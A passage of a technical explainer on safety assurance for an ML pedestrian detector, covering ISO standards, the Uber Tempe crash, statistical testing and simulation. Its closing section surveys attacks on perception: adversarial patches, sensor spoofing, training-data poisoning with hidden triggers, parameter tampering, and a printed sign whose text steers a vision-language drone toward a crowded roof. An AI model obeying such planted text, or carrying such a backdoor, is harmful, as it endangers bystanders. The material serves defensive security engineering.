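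In the specification's causal model, harm starts with a root cause, which produces an error, which can lead to an output insufficiency. In the pushchair case, the root cause is a training set with too few such images, and the error is a score of 0.3 for a person who is there. An error of this size in a single image is usually harmless, and missing someone on a balcony doesn't matter. But in the dark street the errors continue image after image until the car is 10 metres away, so the detector reports the woman too late. That late report is the output insufficiency. It makes the car brake late, which is the hazardous behaviour at vehicle level.

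Engineers can intervene at each link in the causal chain. They can collect more training images, which removes the root cause, or change the rule that turns scores into braking, which keeps some errors from reaching the output. They can also add a radar, so that the car brakes even when the camera misses a person.

To derive requirements for the model, the AI team starts from the safety requirements that the vehicle-level engineers assign to it. It combines them with a definition of the possible inputs, the properties it wants from the model (such as robustness), safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. For the pedestrian detector, "miss at most 1 encounter in 100,000" might become:

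- The network gives every pedestrian in the car's path a score of at least 0.5 in three consecutive images before the car is 23 metres away at 60 km/h.
- "Pedestrian" includes people in wheelchairs and people who push bicycles or pushchairs.
- The requirement holds in unlit streets, in rain and against oncoming headlamps.

The engineers have to state the limit on missed detections per encounter rather than per image. A car at 50 km/h takes about 70 images of the pedestrian as it closes from 50 to 16 metres. The coat, the pushchair and the darkness are the same in all 70, so a network that fails on one image tends to fail on most. If the network instead missed 5% of images at random, it would practically never fail to get three detections in a row, and a figure of 95% per image, like the one Hawkins set for stop signs, would be far more than enough.

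Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for a different component, which determines whether a car is on a motorway where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The requirements include at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The component must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. At five times a second, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours, and 1% of those is 1,800. The two error limits match only if the engineers count something other than individual results, and the requirement does not define what. The example is a proof of concept, but it shows how easily a derived requirement can look more precise than it is.

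When a model meets its requirements for only some of the possible inputs, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to identify the gap and report it to the developers of the surrounding system, as Patel and Jung point out. Those developers can add another sensor or restrict the function, which the AI team usually cannot do alone.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no figure like 1 in 100,000. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The specification instead sets out principles for making an assurance argument specific to each project. This is reasonable, since a threshold for emergency braking would make no sense for an engine controller, and a threshold from 2024 might already be too lax. However, two carmakers can both follow the specification and arrive at very different miss rates. Hodge and colleagues also note that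 it does not say how developers should verify and quantify its requirements.

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO's register lists two preliminary projects for a two-part successor as abandoned, so the work now appears to continue in the full ISO 8800 series registered in October. ISO 21448 is also under review.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system had reported no sensor or system failure.

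The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 107 metres away. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again and then as a bicycle, with several switches back and forth. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

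The software did not determine that the woman was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, preventing the collision would have required braking harder than the 7 m/s² the design allowed. The software held back the brakes for one second, as designed, to avoid emergency stops for false alarms. It then began only a gradual slowdown, because the design reserved hard braking for collisions it could still prevent. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

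NTSB does not use ISO's categories, but its findings fit them fairly well.

| What went wrong | Category |
|---|---|
| The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian | Performance |
| The design made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk | Specification |
| The design discarded an object's history whenever its classification changed | Specification |
| The design delayed emergency braking and ruled out hard braking to soften a collision | Specification |
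| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Elsewhere: system design and risk management |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Elsewhere: supervision, though partly foreseeable misuse |
| Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight were inadequate | Elsewhere: organisation and regulation |

Better classification would have addressed only the first row. The insufficiencies also made each other worse. Unstable classification and the loss of an object's position history would each do little harm without the other. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for an insufficiency that is hazardous only together with those of other elements.

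The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. The design also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Even if it had braked within that limit for all of the last 1.2 seconds, it would have slowed by about 13 km/h and still hit the pedestrian at more than 50 km/h. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The revision changed several things, so it is unclear from the simulation which of them would have been enough.

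In ISO's scheme, this scenario was in the known hazardous area, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained its operators for such encounters.

According to the NTSB, the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. ISO 21448 treats a system's failure to detect a foreseeably inattentive driver as an insufficiency, so the operator's lapse is partly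 attributable to the design. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Volvo's emergency braking, which does the same job as the pedestrian detector, might have saved the woman. Uber had disabled it because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy and a real XC90.

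ISO 21448 could not have prevented any of this, because its predecessor appeared only in 2019 and both documents apply to production vehicles, whereas Uber's car was a prototype.

### The border with malfunction

Suppose 400 of the million training images show a person behind a pushchair at night, and the annotators missed the person in 280 of them. With the usual training method, the best-fitting score for a group of similar images is the share in which the person has a box. Here that is 120 out of 400, or 0.3, which is the score the woman received. In this case the network gave her a low score because it correctly learned from wrong labels.

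A labeller who misses a person has not followed the instructions, so the mistake is a development error and, by the definitions used here, a malfunction. In operation, however, it cannot be distinguished from a performance limit, because the car brakes for most people but too late for some, and no diagnostic check will find anything broken.

The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps them separate because they need different measures. It also explicitly assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety analysis to the dataset itself. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers look for dataset insufficiencies that could affect safety and link every safety requirement on the model to requirements on the data. Under this approach, the overlooked pedestrians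 count as a root cause, regardless of who made the mistake.

The fix for labelling errors still depends on their cause. If a bug in the labelling software deleted the boxes from dark images, developers can treat it as a tool fault, correct the code and show that the bug is gone. If the labelling instructions never mentioned people behind pushchairs, the specification was insufficient and someone has to rewrite it. If tired labellers overlooked people despite clear instructions, a second labeller would catch most of the mistakes. In each case the carmaker also has to retrain the network and measure its miss rate again, because correct labels do not guarantee that the network has learned from them.

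Treating every wrong label as a fault to eliminate would be unworkable. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a training set of a million images contains 1,000 mistakes, and nobody will find them all. Scattered at random, they would probably do little harm, but 280 in the same rare group are enough to make the model miss a pedestrian. It is therefore more useful to set a tolerable error rate for each group of images, derived from the permitted miss rate, than to demand perfect data. This is the approach of ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, even though the wrong labels are human mistakes.

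The two standards can also differ on whether a component matters. ISO 26262 rates a hazard QM, for quality management, if its grades are too low for an ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers too often take this rating to mean that a component cannot cause harm. Their example is the motorway detector described above. If it mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving on a road the system cannot handle, and may leave its lane.

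The engineers grade this hazard S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. The severity and controllability grades are the same under ISO 21448, but because both are above zero, the engineers have to assess the remaining risk. They have to do this even though the situation is rare, which lowered the rating under ISO 26262.

The argument is procedurally sound, but it does not show how often QM components cause harm, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion. The QM rating is also fragile, since a team that judged the situation slightly more common, at E3, would have reached ASIL A. This issue does not affect the pedestrian detector, because both of its hazards are already ASIL B. It matters more for convenience features whose low rating depends on an attentive driver, when using the feature can make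 the driver less attentive.

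## Evidence from data and statistical testing

The carmaker tolerates at most 1 missed night-time encounter in 100,000, and the evidence that the detector meets this limit has to come from data. Engineers train the network on one data set, tune it and compare candidates on a separate validation set, and measure the finished network's performance on a test set used for neither step. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, calls for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

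### From operational design domain to dataset requirements

A description such as "city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day and by night" is too general to determine which images to collect. Engineers have to break the operational design domain down into attributes with ranges, such as street lighting, rain, and the size of a pedestrian in the image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how EASA separates the domain of the whole system from a more detailed one for the learned component. Engineers derive the data requirements from the detailed attributes and ranges, and later check the finished dataset against those requirements.

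ISO/PAS 8800 organises this work as a life cycle. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, implement it (which includes collecting and labelling), verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use, and maintain it after release. Along the way, they analyse it for safety problems. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this with a technique from the chemical industry, in which a team considers how guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" could apply. For the pedestrian detector, "no" might lead someone to notice that the dataset contains no pushchairs at night.

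The table shows what four of the properties could mean for the detector.

| Property | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data include every relevant combination of light, weather and type of pedestrian | Count the images in each combination |
| Representativeness | Test encounters have the same mix as real traffic, for instance 1 pushchair in 1,000 | Compare the mix with traffic surveys |
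| Label accuracy | In each group of images, no more than an agreed share of pedestrians lack a box | Have a second person label a sample |
| Independence | No street or drive supplies both training and test images | Compare locations and dates |

Hawkins works through such requirements for his traffic-sign network for British roads. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. They also find too few images with heavy rain, so they use generative AI to add synthetic images of rain and glare. The added images fill the gap in the dataset, but they do not establish that artificial rain is as difficult for the network as real rain.

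A test set can easily lose its independence from the training data. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give the example of developers who split one video between the training and test sets. At 30 images a second, neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the test would mostly measure how well the network memorised the training images. In Hawkins's approach, people who took no part in development create the final test set.

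Unlike label errors in a training set, those in a test set can hide a network's failures. If the labellers overlook a woman in a dark coat, the network's failure to detect her does not count as a miss. A network trained on labels from the same team may well overlook the same people, and its test score would then overstate its performance. Adding a thermal camera to the test drives would reveal many of these people.

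### Why full coverage is out of reach

To measure completeness, engineers divide each feature into bins and count the combinations of bins that contain at least one image. Hawkins lists six features for the traffic signs. Rain, fog and glare angle have four values each, while ambient light, obscuration and sign damage have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. He requires images only for viable combinations, but even if a third of the 74,304 are impossible, there is an average of about one image for each remaining combination.

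Each additional attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Adding six attributes with four values each to the pedestrian detector's original six would give about 7 million combinations, or seven for every training image.

Engineers can sometimes use physics to reduce the number of input combinations that need data. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four of its inputs alone, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, give 6.1 million combinations. The team removed combinations that cannot occur or pose no danger, such as a large difference in altitude seconds before the aircraft pass each other. This cut the space by roughly 60% and left a list of the combinations that still lacked data. Engineers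 have no comparable equations for ruling out combinations that involve objects such as coats and pushchairs.

Covering every pair of values instead of every full combination is a compromise that needs fewer images. The twelve attributes above have only 927 pairs of values, and one image covers 66 of them. But a dataset that covers all pairs may still contain no image of a person in a dark coat pushing a pushchair on an unlit street.

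Stefani and colleagues point out that coverage also does not prove correct behaviour. One image is enough to fill a bin, and the network may get that image right and the next one wrong.

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which methods an applicant could use to assess data and models. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and finished in May 2024. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and found no method that isolates even a few of them. Every method needed expert interpretation, and those tried on speech data gave no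 helpful results.

According to the project's full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data are supposed to capture. A carmaker that already knew every kind of pedestrian and how often each appears would have little need for the estimate. The project also describes a trade-off, because a model learns rare cases only if developers over-represent them, which makes the data less representative.

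The carmaker can ease the trade-off by composing its training and test sets differently. The training set may contain 20,000 night images of pushchairs, a far larger share than pushchairs have in real traffic. The test set that measures the miss rate needs to match the real proportions, and Hawkins advises against balancing the final test set the way developers balance training data. If engineers add pushchairs to the test set, they have to report those results separately or correct for the overrepresentation.

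### How many encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p, and each encounter is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through one encounter without a miss is 1 − p, and through n encounters (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want to claim with confidence C that the miss rate is no higher than p. They therefore need a test so long that a detector with a miss rate of p would pass by luck with a probability of at most 1 − C:

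(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the detector, the limit p on the miss rate is 1 in 100,000, so the engineers need about 300,000 night-time encounters without a miss. At 0.1 encounters per hour, that takes 3 million hours of driving. The 95% confidence level means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass this test one time in twenty, not that the detector is safe with a probability of 95%.

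Patel and Jung stress that the bound is necessary but not sufficient, since any failure raises the number of encounters needed. With one miss, the engineers need about 474,000 encounters in total, and with two about 630,000. Refuting the claim takes much less testing. If the detector misses someone within the first 500 encounters, the engineers can already be fairly sure that it is too weak, because a detector that just met the limit would miss someone that early only 0.5% of the time.

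A good detector can also easily fail the test. One that misses 1 person in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss. For a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about 1 in 2.8 million. A carmaker that wants to be confident of passing must either build a detector far better than required or plan a longer test that allows some misses. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same effect for learned control policies. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes only about 45 failure-free runs, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

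A Bayesian estimate can seem to need much less testing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* initially assumes that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates this distribution with the test results. The average of the updated distribution is (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which falls to 1 in 100,000 after about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a third of the number above. But a detector with a true miss probability of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass that shorter test 37% of the time. The choice of statistic alone can save the carmaker 2 million hours of driving, so an assessor should ask whether a reported figure is an average or an upper limit.

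*Safety integrity framework* uses a neutral starting point, but engineers can also include what they already know, for instance from an earlier version of the detector. Conservative Bayesian inference includes such knowledge while guarding against optimistic assumptions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists it among the most common methods for estimating the failure rates of self-driving cars. Another method extrapolates from how quickly failures decline as developers fix them, but nobody can trust such a model in advance.

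The formula gives very large numbers in other fields too.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free test | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 100,000 | 3 million hours | 1,000 cars driving 10 hours on 300 days |
| Self-driving cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph for 12.5 years |
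| An aircraft function fails at most once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 1,000 years |

The second row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, which concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. The 1.09 deaths were the benchmark rate for human drivers, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Fleets have since become much larger. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues put Waymo at over 100 million autonomous miles and Tesla at over 9 billion supervised ones. But supervised miles reflect the performance of the car and its driver together. Waymo's total spans many software versions, and strictly, the miles driven before each retraining are evidence only about the earlier network, which is no longer in use.

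The third row uses the customary aviation target for failures that could destroy an aircraft. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same calculation for software and arrives at about three billion runs. Aviation has never demonstrated that rate by testing software. It relies on redundancy and on the process evidence that DO-178C requires, but much of that evidence is not meaningful for a trained network.

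### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a way to estimate the error on new inputs from the training data. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, a model's true error is at most its training error plus a penalty. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A common family, called PAC-Bayes bounds, includes this one:

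true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples, and the guarantee fails with probability at most δ. P is a probability distribution over possible networks that the engineers fix before they see the data. Q is a distribution over networks after training, usually the trained network with a little random noise added to its parameters, and the errors are averages over Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The penalty grows as training moves Q further from P.

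Suppose the pedestrian detector's million training images are independent, its output on each is either right or wrong, and δ is 0.05. If training moved each of the 10 million parameters far enough to add 1 to the divergence, the penalty would be √5, or 224%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless. Researchers call such bounds vacuous, and older bounds for large networks are usually vacuous.

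Even a divergence of zero, which would mean that the network had learned nothing, leaves a penalty of 0.23%. If the network makes no training errors, sharper versions of the formula reduce the penalty to about 0.00106%, which is still slightly above 1 in 100,000. A million images therefore cannot support the requirement in this way, however good the network is.

Recent work has made the bounds for deep networks informative, though not tight. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) describe their bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) avoids the dependence on the number of parameters by using distributions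 over data instead of parameters. Its upper bounds on the error of deep convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, are 8.8% to 9.4%, while the measured error on 10,000 unseen images was 0.8% to 1.0%. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) also avoids this dependence, and compares the network with a simple classifier that labels each input by its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation.

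An ordinary test still gives a much tighter bound than the theory. A network that misclassifies 1.0% of 10,000 unseen images has a true error below about 1.2% at 95% confidence, roughly an eighth of the theoretical guarantee. Both figures depend on future images resembling past ones, so the theoretical bound is looser without assuming any less. Galibert and colleagues reached a similar result on the aviation tasks, where the theoretical bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures of network size used in theoretical bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose between networks by such a measure could pick the worse one.

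### Independence, reuse and changed conditions

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives an example of how little a large sample can establish. A network that detects traffic cones found 2,334 and missed 106. The method assigns this result an uncertainty of only 0.0008 because the sample is large. More uncertainty is then added by hand to account for doubts about the quality of the dataset. The amount added is a judgement, and it may affect the final uncertainty more than the 2,440 observations do.

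If test cars keep driving the same streets, their encounters may not be independent, because they share street lamps, parked cars and even pedestrians. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 21 encounters per street and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3, so 300,000 encounters count as only 100,000 independent ones.

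The problem is worse for single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the per-image hit rate an aviation network needs to meet a required probability of 0.9998 of detecting a particular sign. This conversion is too optimistic when misses come in runs, as they do with the pushchair. Testing complete approaches to a sign avoids this, and the rule of three requires about 15,000 approaches for that probability, which a developer could plausibly collect.

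The second doubt arises when developers use a test set repeatedly. Suppose the detector misses two people in 300,000 encounters. The engineers add similar images to the training data, retrain the network and run the same encounters again. The new network passes, but this is no longer evidence about unfamiliar streets because the engineers built it to pass those encounters, so they need to test it on new ones.

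A milder form of reuse can be corrected statistically. If the carmaker finishes 20 networks and releases whichever passes, there are up to 20 chances for a bad network to pass by luck. Testing each network at 99.75% confidence instead of 95% limits the overall risk of a lucky pass to 5% and doubles the number of encounters needed to about 600,000. Testers who look at the results every week and stop when they like them need a confidence interval that stays valid whenever they stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such an interval, which raises the number of runs only by a small factor.

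Finally, the mix of conditions can change. Among 300,000 typical encounters, about 300 involve a pushchair. If the detector misses none of them, the rule of three supports a miss rate for pushchairs of at most 1 in 100, which just meets the limit while pushchairs make up 1 encounter in 1,000. In a district with ten times as many pushchairs, the same evidence is consistent with up to 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, ten times the limit. The carmaker therefore has to state the mix of conditions along with the miss rate, and check the mix in each new market. Even then, an average over ordinary traffic gives no assurance about worst-case disturbances.

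### Staged scenarios and simulation

Recording 300 encounters with pushchairs crossing the road in the dark would take a long time in traffic, so in scenario-based testing engineers stage them on a track or in a simulator. Passing every scenario is useful, but engineers cannot estimate a miss rate from the results unless they know how often each scenario occurs in traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore models the probabilities of the conditions and draws test cases at random from the model. Many existing test collections do not follow such a distribution, and labelled real data are expensive, so the method works best in combination with simulation.

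Importance sampling lets engineers test rare conditions more often than they occur in traffic and correct for this afterwards. They weight each result by the condition's share of encounters in traffic divided by its share in the test. Suppose pushchairs make up 1 in 1,000 encounters in traffic but 1 in 10 in the test. Each missed pushchair then counts as a hundredth of a miss. If the detector misses 4 of the 1,000 pushchairs in 10,000 test encounters, those misses add 4 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 4 in a million, to the estimated miss rate per encounter. The engineers would need about a million encounters in ordinary traffic to meet as many pushchairs.

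The saving applies only to dangers the engineers already suspect. Even if the detector misses nobody in the other 9,000 encounters, they support a miss rate of about 1 in 3,000 at best. This test is no better at finding problems caused by unknown conditions than any other test with 9,000 encounters.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if engineers can prove that failures occur only within a share w of all inputs, they need to test only those inputs. This reduces the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below p from 3/p to w × 3/p. If only 1% of night-time encounters could produce a miss, 3,000 encounters from that 1% would be enough, instead of 300,000 from the full range. Automated reasoning can sometimes supply such a proof for ordinary software, but not for a neural network that interprets camera images of a city street, because nobody has a mathematical definition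 of the inputs that the proof would rule out.

Simulation can produce large numbers of encounters, but they have to resemble real ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested this for simulated near-collisions between aircraft, with 1.97 million rows of data each for vertical and horizontal avoidance. They compared the distribution of eight inputs with their target distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and four failed by reaching 0.5 or more. For the difference in altitude, the data filled 89.65% of the bins, so coverage looked good, but the divergence was 1.04. Most simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet.

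The result depends heavily on the statistical method. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same altitude data "good". The chi-squared test, a standard check that EASA's guidance mentions, rejected even data that matched their target distribution almost perfectly, because with so many rows it detects negligible differences. Stefani and colleagues also based the target distributions on expert judgement and reused simulations made for another purpose. The experiment therefore shows that a dataset with high coverage can still be badly skewed, but it does not show how far the simulations were from real air traffic.

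A simulator can also produce unrealistic images even when its mix of situations is right. Headlamp glare on a wet windscreen is hard to render, and the network may react to details that no person would notice. To validate the simulator, engineers can stage real encounters on a track, recreate each in simulation, and compare the detector's results. The real miss rate is then at most the simulated miss rate plus the rate at which the detector misses a person on the track but detects them in the simulated version.

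The rule of three applies to that second rate too. If 3,000 paired encounters produce no such disagreement, engineers can claim at 95% confidence that it happens at most once in 1,000 encounters. That bound alone is 100 times the limit for the detector, even if the detector never misses anyone in 10 million simulated encounters. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 real encounters without a disagreement, which is the testing that the simulator was supposed to replace. Engineers can reduce that number if they have evidence that the simulated scenes are harder than the real ones. Simulation is easier to justify for finding triggering conditions, because engineers can restage any simulated miss on a track and see whether it really happens.

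## Malicious attacks: security engineering beside safety engineering

The limit of 1 missed encounter in 100,000 assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Engineers estimate the miss rate from ordinary traffic, where a dangerous mix of clothing, light and background turns up by chance. But even if only one image in a million makes the network fail, an attacker who finds such an image can use it on every attempt.

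Suppose someone attacks the detector in a share a of all encounters, and a share s of those attacks succeed. If p is the miss rate in ordinary traffic, the overall miss rate is:

(1 − a) × p + a × s

A test on 300,000 ordinary encounters puts an upper limit only on p, the chance of missing a pedestrian in ordinary conditions. If p is exactly at that limit, the million cars miss 300 people a year. If 1 pedestrian in 100,000 then starts to wear a printed coat that always works, a × s, the share of pedestrians wearing the coat times its success rate, is also 1 in 100,000, and the cars miss 600. Engineers can measure s for a pattern they have, but not for one that nobody has designed yet, and a depends on how many people decide to wear the coat.

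### Four kinds of attack

**Disturbed inputs.** The printed coat changes what the camera records, while other attacks interfere with the sensor itself. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found 20 methods, including stickers on traffic signs, laser pulses that add false points to a lidar scan, and radio signals that mislead radar. Most of the studies test attacks on one sensor at a time. Carmakers combine sensors partly so that one can make up for another's failure, but an attacker can then target the rule that reconciles their readings. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this, though only in simulation, with a combined infrared and lidar attack that produced a phantom object.

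Systems that can read are also open to attack through text placed in their surroundings. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments on vision-language models, which process images and text together. In a simulated emergency landing, a suitably worded sign made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time. The pedestrian detector is immune to this attack because it takes no instructions from text.

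An attacker who can add or alter training images can poison a network so that it performs worse in general, or so that it fails only when a particular mark is in view. A detector with this hidden trigger could pass all 300,000 test encounters, because nobody in them carries the mark. Poisoning can also look like carelessness. If a malicious labeller had left out the 280 people behind pushchairs, the dataset would be identical to the one that tired labellers produced.

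An attacker can tamper with a model after training by changing its parameters on the developer's computers, in a software update or in the car. The checksum that protects against flipped bits offers little protection here, since an attacker who can replace the parameters can often replace the stored checksum too. A digital signature is harder to bypass, because the car checks it with a public key and only the holder of the matching secret key can produce a valid one.

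In an extraction attack, an attacker copies a model from a purchased car's memory, or approximates it by training another model on its outputs for many images. This harms nobody directly, but the attacker can then use the copy to test patterns meant to fool the original for as long as they like.

### Attacks on real cars and drones

Published attacks usually work well on the networks their inventors used, but that is little evidence of how well they work on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Each attack used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car. The team did not know the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available ones. Not every car recognises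 both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network.

The researchers tested each combination three times on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away from the sign. The stickers worked in all three runs for two combinations, both involving a stop sign and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications.

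With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a success rate of up to 63% (at 95% confidence, by the exact formula that the rule of three approximates). The results therefore show that the attacks don't transfer reliably between cars, but not that any particular car is safe from them.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers work at each with an independent probability of 90%, they hide the sign only 35% of the time. A fake sign has an advantage, because the car needs to detect it only once. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, it succeeds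 65% of the time.

The pedestrian detector has no such memory, but a similar asymmetry applies. The coat has to prevent three consecutive detections throughout the approach, whereas a picture of a person needs to fool the network in only three images to make the car brake. Hard braking in front of a lorry may therefore be the easier of the detector's two hazards for an attacker to cause.

Drones seem to be more exposed. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person and keep their distance by holding the person's size in the image constant. When the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracking network draws too small a box, so the drone behaves as if the person were moving away and flies closer. In closed-loop flights with a drone they had built, and whose network they knew, the attack pulled the drone close enough for capture or a crash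 every time. They also captured or crashed commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir without knowing their networks. Xie and colleagues point out that the person with the umbrella may be the victim of a stalker, so an attack need not be malicious.

*Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the stabilised camera of a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres. Across bench and flight trials, the attack's average success rate was 79.1% for switching the drone to the wrong target and 95.5% for disabling its tracking.

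Evidence on pedestrian detection in moving cars is more limited. In a typical test, reported in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian stood still facing the camera with a pattern on a sheet of A4 paper fixed to their chest, while a phone filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. These conditions do not resemble those of a person crossing a dark street in front of a car at 50 km/h. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time without changing what the complete driving system did.

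### A threat analysis of the pedestrian detector

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434), the road sector's standard for attacks, defines risk as a combination of an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. It uses feasibility where ISO 26262 uses exposure, because the number of future attackers cannot be known.

The analysis starts with assets, meaning anything whose compromise could cause damage. For the pedestrian detector, these assets include the training images, the parameters, the update channel and the correctness of the output. The team writes a damage scenario for each asset. The scenario for the output is that the car hits someone at 50 km/h because the detector reported nobody. The team then rates each scenario's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. A possible death makes the safety impact severe, the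 highest of four grades.

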